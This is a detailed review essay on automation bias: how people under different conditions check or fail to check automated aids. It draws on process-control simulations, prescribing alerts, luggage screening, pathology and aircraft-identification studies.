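Reduced attention does no harm as long as the aid is right. The operator sends the same crew to the same valve as a more careful colleague would, but sooner. Reduced attention leads to errors when the aid misses a fault or names the wrong one.

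The outcome changes the operator's tendency to skip checks through one of two feedback loops. If the operator skips a reading and nothing goes wrong, they save some effort and have a reason to skip more next time. Parasuraman and Manzey call this learned carelessness, and it can reinforce itself. If the aid fails and the operator notices, they trust it less and go back to checking.

Reichenbach and colleagues point out that the carelessness loop is more likely to continue when the aid is more reliable, because skipped checks then seldom have consequences. In a made-up example, suppose an operator starts by opening 95% of the necessary parameters, and each correct diagnosis lowers that share by 1% of its current value. After 20 correct diagnoses the operator opens 78%, and after 100 only 35%. If each failure restores the share to 95%, an aid that fails once in 20 diagnoses will fail while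 the operator is still opening most of the necessary parameters, but one that fails once in 100 will fail when the operator is opening only about a third of them.

The model therefore makes two testable predictions. After a longer run of correct diagnoses, operators should check less and make more commission errors when the aid is wrong. After a failure, they should check more and make fewer of these errors.

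### False diagnoses in training

The Berlin group behind the AutoCAMS studies first tested the effect of failures in an experiment that Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published in 2008. In it, 24 people used an aid that diagnosed faults and advised on repairs. During training, the aid gave some of them false diagnoses. For the others it was always right, and they were only told that it could fail. Both groups then worked with an aid that was reliable until it gave a false diagnosis.

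Participants who had encountered false diagnoses from the aid in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than a comparison group that had not. Both groups had been warned that the aid could fail, so seeing it fail increased checking beyond any effect of the warning.

Five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the false diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that these people had generally relied on the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly, and that only a minority of those who checked everything necessary made the error. This supports the model's claim that reduced attention leads to error. It is much weaker evidence about whether the training prevented errors, because so few occurred. With two groups of 12, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had been in one group.

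The error rate also varies widely between AutoCAMS experiments. Among people who had not seen a false diagnosis before, about 74% followed one in the missed-alarm study, 43% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and 20% in their second. The studies used different versions of the task, and some false diagnoses may be easier to spot. These differences are as large as any effect training could plausibly have, so the effect of failures has to be estimated from comparisons within a single experiment.

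### One failure at the start of a session

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned 88 participants to four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses from the aid, in one 30-minute block, before it gave a false one. The other two received 20 correct diagnoses, over four blocks, before the false one. In each pair, one group had also received a false diagnosis at the first fault of the session.

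The table shows how many people in each group followed the false diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The commission error rate was 4.5% among the 44 people who had already seen the aid fail once, compared with 20.5% among those who had not. The difference was statistically significant, but one more error in the group that had seen a failure would have made it non-significant.

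Manzey and colleagues compared checking in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, counting only the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Participants who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary parameters, and the others opened 92.0%. The second group therefore left about three times as many unchecked (8.0% against 2.6%). The extra checking did not take reliably longer overall.

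Manzey and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that the more complete checking reduced the risk of a commission error, though it is plausible. The two groups whose checking they compared made almost the same number of errors, three and two. Most of the difference in errors comes from the groups that worked for only half an hour, where the split was six to none, and Manzey and colleagues give no checking scores for those groups.

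The early failure may have done more than make people careful. It gave participants practice in recognising a reading that contradicts the aid and in finding the true fault themselves. It may also have led them to guess what the experiment was about. A student who sees the aid misdiagnose the first fault has good reason to expect another wrong diagnosis before the session ends, but an operator in a real control room may not. These participants were probably also more careful, since they opened more readings even when the aid was right, but the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from that.

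### Trust recovered but checking did not fall back

The same two groups rated their trust in the aid before each block and at the end, on a ten-point scale. Manzey and colleagues hid this question among 17 others about trust and reliability, so that participants would not guess its importance.

Both groups began with fairly high trust. In the group that had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed at the end. In the group that saw the early failure, trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but never caught up with the other group's. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

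Neither group's checking changed reliably from block to block, even though trust rose in both. The group with the early failure kept opening nearly all the necessary parameters as its trust recovered. In the other group, the share of necessary parameters opened stayed much the same over time.

People's reported trust in the aid was therefore a poor guide to changes in how they checked it, at least over two hours. A manager who asks the tank operators every month how much they trust the aid might see their ratings rise after each quiet month without learning whether they still read the flow meter. Operators' trust could also return to normal while they continued to check the aid carefully.

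### Weak evidence for learned carelessness

These results fit the caution loop fairly well. They support the carelessness loop much less, although Manzey and colleagues write that both loops determined how thoroughly people checked and how likely they were to err.

People who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made commission errors about as often (5 of 44) as people who had seen five (6 of 44). If success made people careless, the first group should have made more of these errors, and the difference should have been clearest among people who had seen no earlier failure. Among those people, the rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses (13.6%) than after five (27.3%).

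The groups are too small to rule out the predicted effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for that last comparison runs from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 11. A steep rise in errors after 15 more successes is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The checking scores are a more sensitive test because they draw on every fault in the session. If each correct diagnosis had lowered the share of necessary parameters checked by 1% of its current value, as in the invented example, the average would have fallen from about 93% in the first block to about 80% in the last. That 13-point fall is more than twice the 5.4-point difference the experiment detected between the groups, so carelessness on that scale would almost certainly have shown up.

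The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, since participants cut back mainly on readings they didn't need. Under the model, this could be the start of learned carelessness, but it is equally consistent with learning to check efficiently.

Practice is one possible reason why carelessness did not appear. People in the longer sessions had diagnosed 15 more faults than those in the shorter ones, so they knew the plant better. If practice made a contradiction easier to recognise while success made people less careful, the two effects could have cancelled out in the error rates. Practice explains the checking scores less well, because knowing the plant better is no reason to keep opening every necessary reading.

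Another possibility is that the loop never properly started. To learn that skipping a reading is safe, an operator first has to skip one, and participants who opened more than nine in ten of the necessary parameters rarely did. They were in a laboratory for a few hours, and the experimenters had told them always to check. An operator alone on a night shift with a report to finish has more occasion to skip a reading and find that nothing happens. Twenty diagnoses are also very few compared with real work.

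Operators could also grow more careless in a way that the click log would not show. An operator may keep opening the flow meter out of habit but pay less and less attention to the number, as four people in the second experiment may have done. If this inattention had built up quickly, however, the longer sessions should have ended in more errors, and they did not.

Learned carelessness remains a reasonable hypothesis about long use of a dependable aid, but it has little support as an explanation of what happens within two hours in AutoCAMS. The early stages of such a session may even matter more than the later ones, since the highest error rate came after only five correct diagnoses. The 44 people who met a false diagnosis at their first fault had seen the aid succeed only in a short practice trial. Their error rate at that fault would show how many people follow wrong advice almost from the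 outset, but Manzey and colleagues do not report it.

### The first failure

In the second experiment, people were more than four times as likely to follow a false diagnosis if it was the first they had seen. Similarly, in the missed-alarm study, most people in the group that had only received a warning missed the first silent fault but caught the second. Researchers call this pattern a first-failure effect.

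The first failure is especially valuable to researchers because it is the only one that shows how people behave before they have experienced the aid going wrong. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct performance. Each participant has only one first failure, so the data are noisier than an average over ten failures per person would be. But that average would mostly describe people who already knew that the aid made mistakes.

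The effect gives employers a reason to consider whether operators should first see the aid fail in a simulator or on the job. If the aid first fails at the tank, a crew digs up the wrong valve while the leak continues, and at a more dangerous plant the operator may have no chance to correct the mistake. The same failure in a simulator takes only a few minutes of the operator's time.

### Why caution stays with one function

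A trainer who wants to use this effect has to decide which kind of failure to stage. In the Berlin group's experiments, trainees who experienced false diagnoses got better only at checking diagnoses, and those who experienced missed alarms got better only at sampling information between alarms.

Bahner and colleagues infer that participants saw the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, each with its own reliability. Trust researchers call this high functional specificity. Bahner and colleagues contrast it with an earlier finding by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray that participants' distrust of one function of a system spread to others.

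Operators often have good reason to judge an aid's alarms separately from its diagnoses. Suppose that during training the aid at the tank misses two faults out of ten and correctly diagnoses the other eight. The operator becomes less confident in the alarm, because the tank can be faulty when the aid is silent, but more confident in the diagnoses, because all eight were right. False diagnoses have the opposite effect, because each one comes with an alarm that correctly signals that something is wrong.

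Which of an aid's functions an operator should distrust after a failure depends on why the aid failed. A broken level sensor could make the aid miss one leak and misdiagnose the next, so an operator who finds a broken sensor should suspect both the alarms and the diagnoses. A badly chosen alarm threshold affects only the alarms. Participants in AutoCAMS saw that the aid had failed but had little way of knowing why, and they seem to have distrusted only the function that failed.

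A later experiment suggests that the narrower conclusion can lead to errors. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with an automatic fault-repair system. For some the system was fully reliable, for others it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for the rest it sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, misdiagnoses led to many more automation bias errors than missed faults did.

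Bahner and colleagues regard functional specificity as desirable because it lets operators match their trust to how reliable each function is. They advise that training include failures of every function that can fail. For the tank, that means some faults without an alarm and some alarms with the wrong diagnosis. Operators trained only on faults without an alarm may watch the level closely but accept whatever diagnosis the aid gives when an alarm sounds.

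### Can training prevent automation bias?

These findings seem to conflict with the 2010 review, whose abstract states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey, an author of both the review and the experiments, evidently saw no contradiction, since the 2012 article cites the review when it recommends that training include experience of failures.

Experiencing the aid's failures reduced commission errors in the second experiment but did not prevent them all. Two of the 44 people who had this experience still followed the false diagnosis. One may have been unlucky and the other careless, or both may have looked at the relevant information without taking it in. Either way, an organisation cannot assume that a trained operator will catch every wrong diagnosis.

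The review's claim about instructions is better supported. Every participant in the second experiment had been clearly told to check each diagnosis, yet one in five of those who had not previously seen the aid fail still followed a false one. More forceful instructions reduced commission errors in Skitka's flight task but did not eliminate them.

What people practise also matters. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and both experts and beginners show it. The model would predict this, because ordinary practice with a good aid consists almost entirely of successes, which give operators no reason to become more careful and may give them reasons to become less so. An operator with ten years at the tank may have met fewer wrong diagnoses than a student meets in one afternoon of failure training. More experience of the job therefore does not make up for a lack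 of experience with the aid's failures.

It is much less clear how long the benefit lasts. In the second experiment, one early failure was associated with more complete checking for the rest of a two-hour session. In the experiment with the one-week gap, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. Differences in checking may have persisted, since trust and checking had already diverged in AutoCAMS. All the groups were also encountering new failures during the test, which would tend to make them more alike regardless of their earlier training. Neither result shows whether a failure in a simulator still affects how an operator checks many months later.

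If the effect does fade, trainers could repeat the failures, but they would have to decide how many to stage. In the missed-alarm study, the aid missed two out of ten faults during training. An operator who expected that rate from an aid that misses one fault in a thousand would spend far too much time watching the plant. The second experiment suggests that so many failures may be unnecessary, since a single false diagnosis made a measurable difference. Trainers could also tell operators that failures are more common in training than they will be at work. That would correct the operators' idea of the failure rate, but it might also weaken the lesson, because a failure announced in advance is more like a warning, and participants in these experiments had already been warned.

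## Workload, fatigue, accountability and second operators

An operator who has learned to distrust the aid a little still needs time and energy to check it. At the water tank, a second alarm, a sleepless night or a manager waiting for a decision could each make checking harder. An employer has some control over these conditions, and can also hold the operator accountable for mistakes or assign a second operator.

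### Competing tasks

In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. The automation handled most malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. They caught 33% of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engines, and they caught nearly every malfunction whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

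The participants could therefore recognise the failures, and steady automation led them to miss them only when they also had other work. This supports the claim in Parasuraman and Manzey's model that a tendency to rely on a system reduces attention mainly when other tasks compete for it.

The detection rates do not show whether busy participants looked at the engine gauges less or looked without taking them in. Looking less is the obvious explanation, because someone steering with a joystick has to look away from the target to see a gauge. But participants in the superimposed-display study missed failures without having to look away, so competition for attention can cause operators to miss failures without reducing sampling.

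Participants in the 1993 experiments saw many more failures than operators of good automation do. A later experiment with the same three tasks therefore included only one automation failure in a 30-minute session. People who did all three tasks were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine malfunctions without automation. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

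That decline looks like the learned carelessness that hardly appeared in AutoCAMS, but it may also reflect people's tendency to get worse at watching for rare events, even when they have no automation to trust. It also occurred in a group that only did a simple visual vigilance task. AutoCAMS participants who tested a diagnosis had an alarm that signalled when to look, which may have protected them from this kind of decline.

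### Time pressure

Time pressure could in theory improve decisions when an aid is more accurate than the person using it, because people who have no time to second-guess the aid might follow it more often. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested this in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants inspected X-ray images alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one, and those under time pressure had 4.5 seconds per image.

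Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how people searched X-ray images to find out what they leave out when hurried. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in images that were covered except for a small window, which participants moved with the mouse. Some had ten seconds per image and others had five. In half the trials, a green or red signal showed whether an aid had judged the bag safe or dangerous. The aid was right 85% of the time.

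On bags without a weapon, hurried participants uncovered less of the image before deciding, so time pressure reduced sampling. On bags with a weapon, they uncovered about as much as unhurried participants but moved the window faster, and their miss rate was about nine percentage points higher. Less attentive processing could explain the extra misses, but the total area uncovered does not show whether the window passed over the weapon. The researchers also counted a failure to answer in time as a "no weapon" response, so some misses may have been timeouts.

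Participants who had the aid's advice also sampled less, giving up the search sooner on bags without a weapon. This was fairly reasonable, because 22 of the 23 bags the aid cleared in each block of 60 were safe. Its red signals were much less dependable, with eight false alarms among 37. Still, an airport may not be willing to miss a weapon in one out of 23 cleared bags, and a screener who stops searching early is less likely to find it.

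Hurried participants did not rely on the aid more than unhurried ones. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments in which time pressure did increase reliance had used much stricter time limits. Participants in the 2021 experiment also had little reason to rely on the aid, because they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. Time pressure may have a different effect where the aid is more accurate than the person checking it, as can happen in pathology.

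### A night without sleep

Tired operators might save effort by checking less. Hockey, Wastell and Sauer found that people who ran a life-support simulation after a night without sleep kept up their performance on the main task but sampled less information while monitoring the system. The Berlin group used AutoCAMS to test whether tired operators would also check less when they had an automated aid.

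Thirty-two engineering students each did two sessions, one week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other ran from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students used the aid that only gives a diagnosis, and half used the one that also carries out the repair. The aid was right throughout the first session and gave one false diagnosis late in the second. The order of the sessions varied, so 16 students received the false diagnosis by day and 16 received it at night.

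| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Necessary parameters opened | 92% | 97% |
| Checking time | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Followed the false diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Students checked more thoroughly when sleepy than when rested. The share of necessary parameters they left unchecked fell from 8% when rested to 3% when sleepy, and the type of aid made no reliable difference. Every student worked in both states, so differences in how careful people are cannot explain the change.

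It is less clear whether the students also paid more attention to the readings they opened. Checking time rose by 16%, while the share of necessary readings they opened rose by only about 5%, so they probably spent longer on each one. They may have been studying the values more closely or just thinking more slowly. Recall questions after the false diagnosis could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not ask any.

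The difference in commission errors is large, but it would not have been statistically significant if there had been a second error at night. The two groups of 16 also differed in when they first used the aid, which was at night for those who received the false diagnosis by day and by day for the others. The evidence that tired people made fewer errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that they sampled more information.

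Among the 16 students who received the false diagnosis during the day, how much they checked was closely linked to whether they caught the error. The nine who caught it had opened an average of 94.9% of the necessary parameters across the aided blocks, and 100% when the diagnosis was false. The seven who followed it had opened an average of 75.5% across the aided blocks, and 61.5% when the diagnosis was false. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, most people who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the necessary parameters.

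The seven also checked less and less as the session went on, which is the clearest sign of learned carelessness in any of these AutoCAMS experiments. But the researchers selected them because of their error, so the decline may be limited to a minority rather than a general effect of working with a reliable aid. That could also help explain why average checking scores stayed flat in other experiments, since a few people checking less would barely change the average of a large group.

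Students took extra care at night, but they also rated the work as more effortful and were slower to click on the communication link. They grew slower still as the night went on, even while they had the aid. In the last block, students had to diagnose faults by themselves again, and those who had been using the most automated aid took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day. An employer who looked only at how well tired operators checked the aid would miss these problems.

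The researchers' main explanation is that tired people know they are at risk of making mistakes, so they put more effort into the task that matters most and less into the others. They also suggest that checking may have helped the students stay awake. If so, tired operators would do extra checking mainly when they had little else to do, and they might check less on a busy night shift. One sleepless night in a paid experiment is also a poor guide to how people work after a week of short sleep.

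### Being answerable for accuracy or speed

The sleepy students made an extra effort unprompted. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to produce such an effort by making people accountable, in an experiment with 181 students published in 2000. Different groups were accountable for different aspects of their work, such as accuracy or response speed. Students could check the aid's messages on a second monitor.

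Students who were answerable for accuracy or for their overall performance made fewer automation-related errors, but being answerable for speed did not help. The rule for when a check is worth making may explain this difference. Accountability for accuracy makes a wrong decision worse for the operator, which raises L, while accountability for speed makes the time spent on the second monitor a greater drawback, which raises c. For example, if the manager at the tank will ask about every crew that goes to the wrong place, the operator has a personal reason to read the flow meter. If the manager asks only how quickly the crew left, reading the meter adds a delay that the operator has to explain.

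Students who never looked at the second monitor could not tell a wrong instruction from a right one, so the fewer commission errors among students held accountable for accuracy suggest that they looked at it more often. They may also have read it more carefully. Only more careful reading would help someone who already looks at the right data.

However, the improvement may have come from having a clear goal rather than from social pressure. Telling people that they will have to answer for their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal, and a clear goal can increase effort even if nobody asks for an explanation afterwards. To separate the two effects, researchers could give two groups the same accuracy target and tell only one to expect an interview at the end. If both groups did equally well, an employer could get the benefit by setting clear priorities, without a system for holding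 people to account.

Accountability worked less well with professionals. When Mosier and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps all the pilots already felt some responsibility, so an experimenter's demand added little.

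The researchers found the link with felt accountability in an analysis they carried out afterwards, and they could not assign pilots to feel responsible. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say that they feel accountable. The finding connects accountability with sampling as well as with errors, but it does not show airlines how to make pilots feel accountable if they don't already.

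### A partner and a reminder

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

This was the experiment in which some students learned about both types of error before they began. Of the 144 students, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. In each pair, according to Skitka's report to NASA, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. Both partners were responsible for watching the instruments, but the "co-pilot" also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve. Across all conditions, students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six chances for each.

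Two independent observers should make far fewer errors than one. A commission rate of 3.25 in six is about 54%. If each partner had that chance of overlooking a wrong instruction and either could stop it, both would overlook it only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54), and pairs would have made about 1.8 commission errors out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, a benefit that large would almost certainly have shown up, so the partners cannot have acted as independent checks.

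One reason may be that both partners received the same message from the aid. If a wrong instruction leads both people to expect the same gauge reading, they are likely to make the same mistake. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In one earlier experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. A simpler explanation is that the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, and competing tasks made people miss failures in the 1993 experiments. A second person whose only task was checking might have done better.

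Mosier's group ran a parallel simulator study with professional crews, published in 2001, and found that crews of two still made both kinds of error. But, as Skitka notes, that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so the evidence that a partner does not reduce errors comes from the study of students.

Reminders did no better than partners at reducing errors. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, but it did not reduce either type of error. Because it appeared every time, it could not show students which instructions to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it. The prompt did not reduce errors among the professional crews either.

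Students who were taught that they *must* check every instruction made an average of 3.31 commission errors, not reliably fewer than those who were taught only that they could check. The lesson about both types of error may have worked better because it gave students a reason to check as well as an instruction.

These results do not show what the students looked at, because the gauges were always in view and nobody tracked the students' eyes. A student who saw the word "Verify" might have ignored it, or might have glanced at the gauge and still followed the aid. The experiment shows that partners and prompts did not reduce errors, but it does not show why. They might not have increased sampling, or they might have increased it without making students take in more.

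### Making the data easier to reach

If busy or hurried operators leave readings unopened because each one takes time, a designer can make the readings quicker to reach. At the tank, the flow meter could appear next to the message about a blocked valve instead of on another screen. This should lead operators to check more parameters, but they may still look at a reading without taking it in.

Suppose the flow meter in the detection chain is on another screen and a busy operator opens it for 60% of diagnoses. If the chances of noticing a contradiction (80%) and acting on it (95%) are the same as before, the operator catches 46% of the cases in which the aid mistakes a leak for a blocked valve. If the designer moves the meter next to the message and the operator looks at it 95% of the time, the figure rises to 72%.

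Those figures apply only if operators read the meter as carefully as before. Operators who open another screen to check the flow do so because they want to know it, but they may pay less attention to it once it appears beside every message. If their chance of noticing a contradiction falls from 80% to about 50%, they will catch no more errors with the new display than with the old one.

A designer could try to make operators use the reading as well as see it. The screen could show the tank level and inflow first, ask the operator what they suggest, and only then display the aid's diagnosis. Rieger and Manzey recommend this order, which requires operators to interpret the data before the aid's diagnosis can influence what they expect. But the extra step takes time, as would a hospital's requirement that mammogram readers make a provisional decision, so it loses some of the speed that easier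 access was supposed to provide.

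## Checking automated advice in medicine and in work with AI

The operator at the water tank can check a report of a blocked valve with two readings, but a doctor who gets a drug warning has to compare a long reference text with the patient's history. Someone who asks a chatbot a question could check the answer against almost anything on the internet. The raw data in these settings are often text or images, and usually nobody can list the necessary parameters in advance. This makes it harder for researchers to tell whether people leave evidence unopened or open it without taking it in.

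### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Electronic prescribing systems show an alert when a doctor orders a medicine that may harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the alerts are wrong. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. For the remaining three, the alerts were off.

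Students could open a standard drug reference at any point. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

| | Alerts off | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

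For wrong alerts, the first row gives the omission error rate and the second row gives the commission error rate. The second row also gives a baseline for commission errors, which the 1999 flight experiment lacked. The safe medicine was also on the list when the alerts were off, and students rarely left it out, so the false alarm accounts for most of the 64.3% commission error rate.

If a missed danger and a needlessly withheld medicine count equally, correct alerts prevented about 0.43 errors per patient and wrong alerts added about 0.86. At those rates, the system would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong for fewer than a third of patients. Every patient in the experiment had a dangerous medicine on the list. On a real ward most prescriptions are safe, so alerts have fewer errors to prevent and the threshold would be lower.

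### Opened and unopened drug references

The prescribing system also logged which references the students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these logs for six of the nine patients, leaving out the three cases in which the experimenters had interrupted the students.

| | Alerts off, dangerous medicine | Wrong alerts, dangerous medicine with no alert | Wrong alerts, safe medicine with a false alarm |
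|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for that medicine | 47% | 15% | 49% |
| Made an error after opening it | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| Made an error without opening it | 57% | 83% | 83% |

When the alert system was on but did not warn of the danger, students opened the relevant reference about a third as often as when the system was off. This is good evidence that the system reduced sampling, because the same students worked under both conditions. It is less clear that the missing alert alone caused the drop, because it always came with a false alarm about another medicine, and students may have spent their effort checking that one.

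Students who made omission errors were more likely to have left the relevant reference unopened than those who made commission errors. Of the 185 omission errors made with wrong alerts, 168 (91%) came from students who had not opened the reference for the dangerous medicine. For commission errors, the figure was 96 of 147 (65%). Students can see from a false alarm which reference to open, but they get no such hint when an alert is missing.

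Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, citing Manzey and colleagues, partly attribute the errors students made after opening a reference to looking but not seeing. The evidence for this is weaker. With the alerts off, 35% of the students who opened the right reference still missed the danger, although they had no aid to rely on. With wrong alerts, 46% did, but only 37 references were opened in that condition, so the difference could easily be chance. Some students probably did not understand what they read, or did not connect it with the patient.

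The log is also harder to interpret for a drug reference than for a flow meter. A click in AutoCAMS uncovers one number, but a click in the prescribing system opened a page of text in which the warning that mattered might be a single line. A student who skimmed the page and never reached that line failed to sample it, but looks the same in the log as one who read the line without taking it in. Viewing time helps a little. When alerts were wrong, students who made a commission error spent 23.6% of their time on references, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. But these percentages cover all the references they opened, and students may have spent extra time because they had already noticed a problem.

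A student who never opened a reference may still have checked the advice. With the alerts off, 43% of the students who never opened the relevant reference avoided the error anyway, most likely because they already knew that the medicine was unsuitable. An experienced doctor would know more and so open fewer references. Leaving information unopened is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to check in medicine than in AutoCAMS, where nobody could know a reading without uncovering it.

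### When checking is the hard part

The students had no second task and no time limit. After the flight simulations of the 1990s, many researchers had concluded that automation bias occurs only when people have competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found it in single tasks as well. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's advice was hard to verify. They also found that few studies had tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it.

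Their explanation is plausible for prescribing. The simpler cases contained six pieces of information, such as a condition, an allergy or a requested medicine, and the harder ones contained 17. Any two might interact, which makes 15 pairs in a simple case and 136 in a hard one. Most pairs are harmless, but the student has to know which ones are, and that is much harder than looking at an engine gauge.

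But the harder cases did not produce more automation bias. With wrong alerts, students missed the danger in 79% of simple cases and 75% of hard ones, although they spent a smaller share of their time on references in the hard cases (19.5% against 33.6%). Lyell and colleagues note that students missed almost half the dangers even in simple cases without alerts. Both versions may have been difficult enough for the students to rely on the aid. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about really easy checks.

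### Mammograms and tumour cells

All the evidence in an image is available from the start, so checking means searching the image and judging what is there. In a 2004 study, Alberdi and colleagues compared people reading mammograms with and without a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the aid failed to mark, readers without it detected 46% and readers with it detected only 21%. These figures cover only cancers the aid missed, so they don't show that readers were worse with the aid overall. They also don't show whether readers with the aid searched less or had a higher threshold for recalling patients.

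More recent evidence comes from pathology. Before some genetic tests, a pathologist has to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, usually by eye because counting takes too long. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

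With the AI's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI changed an expert's judgement about whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a wrong judgement.

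The 7% cannot be compared directly with the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the flight experiment, because the two figures have different denominators. The 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong to begin with, and neither could produce this kind of error. The rate among the judgements that could produce it must be higher. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate by eye do not always give the same answer twice, and a shift from 27% to 23% is enough to cross the cutoff. To measure this variation, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the images twice without help.

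There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, but the difference may be due to chance because the cases were so few and the errors so varied. There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The scale is flawed because it counts any change of mind as reliance, even one away from the AI's estimate, but a separate model that accounts for direction also suggests that reliance increased. In the luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, however, hurried participants did not rely on the aid more.

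None of this is clearly a case of reduced sampling, less attentive processing or discounting. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, sees that the AI's estimate is 20%, and settles on 30%. The expert may have examined the whole image carefully. No single cell can show that the AI's estimate is wrong, and averaging two imperfect estimates is often a sensible way to reduce error. The experiment recorded the experts' estimates but not where they looked or zoomed in, so it cannot distinguish those who re-examined the tissue from those who simply averaged the two estimates.

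### Job applicants and enemy aircraft

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, recorded what people inspected while choosing job applicants with a dashboard that summarised the applicants' data and displayed an AI system's recommendations. The researchers measured "verification intensity" by the time participants spent, the clicks they made and the pages they visited. Participants who scored higher on this measure chose more suitable applicants.

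Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its advice more than those who received only general information. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking, which is surprising because accountability for accuracy reduced errors in the flight simulations. A written reminder of responsibility may be too weak to have the same effect as expecting to explain one's decisions to somebody.

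Unlike the checking scores in AutoCAMS, verification intensity is not measured against a standard. A participant who clicked forty times on a dashboard might have been comparing applicants carefully or struggling to find the right page. More clicking was linked to better choices, which suggests that the clicks helped on average, but more conscientious people may both click more and choose better.

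Many studies record only the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

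In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

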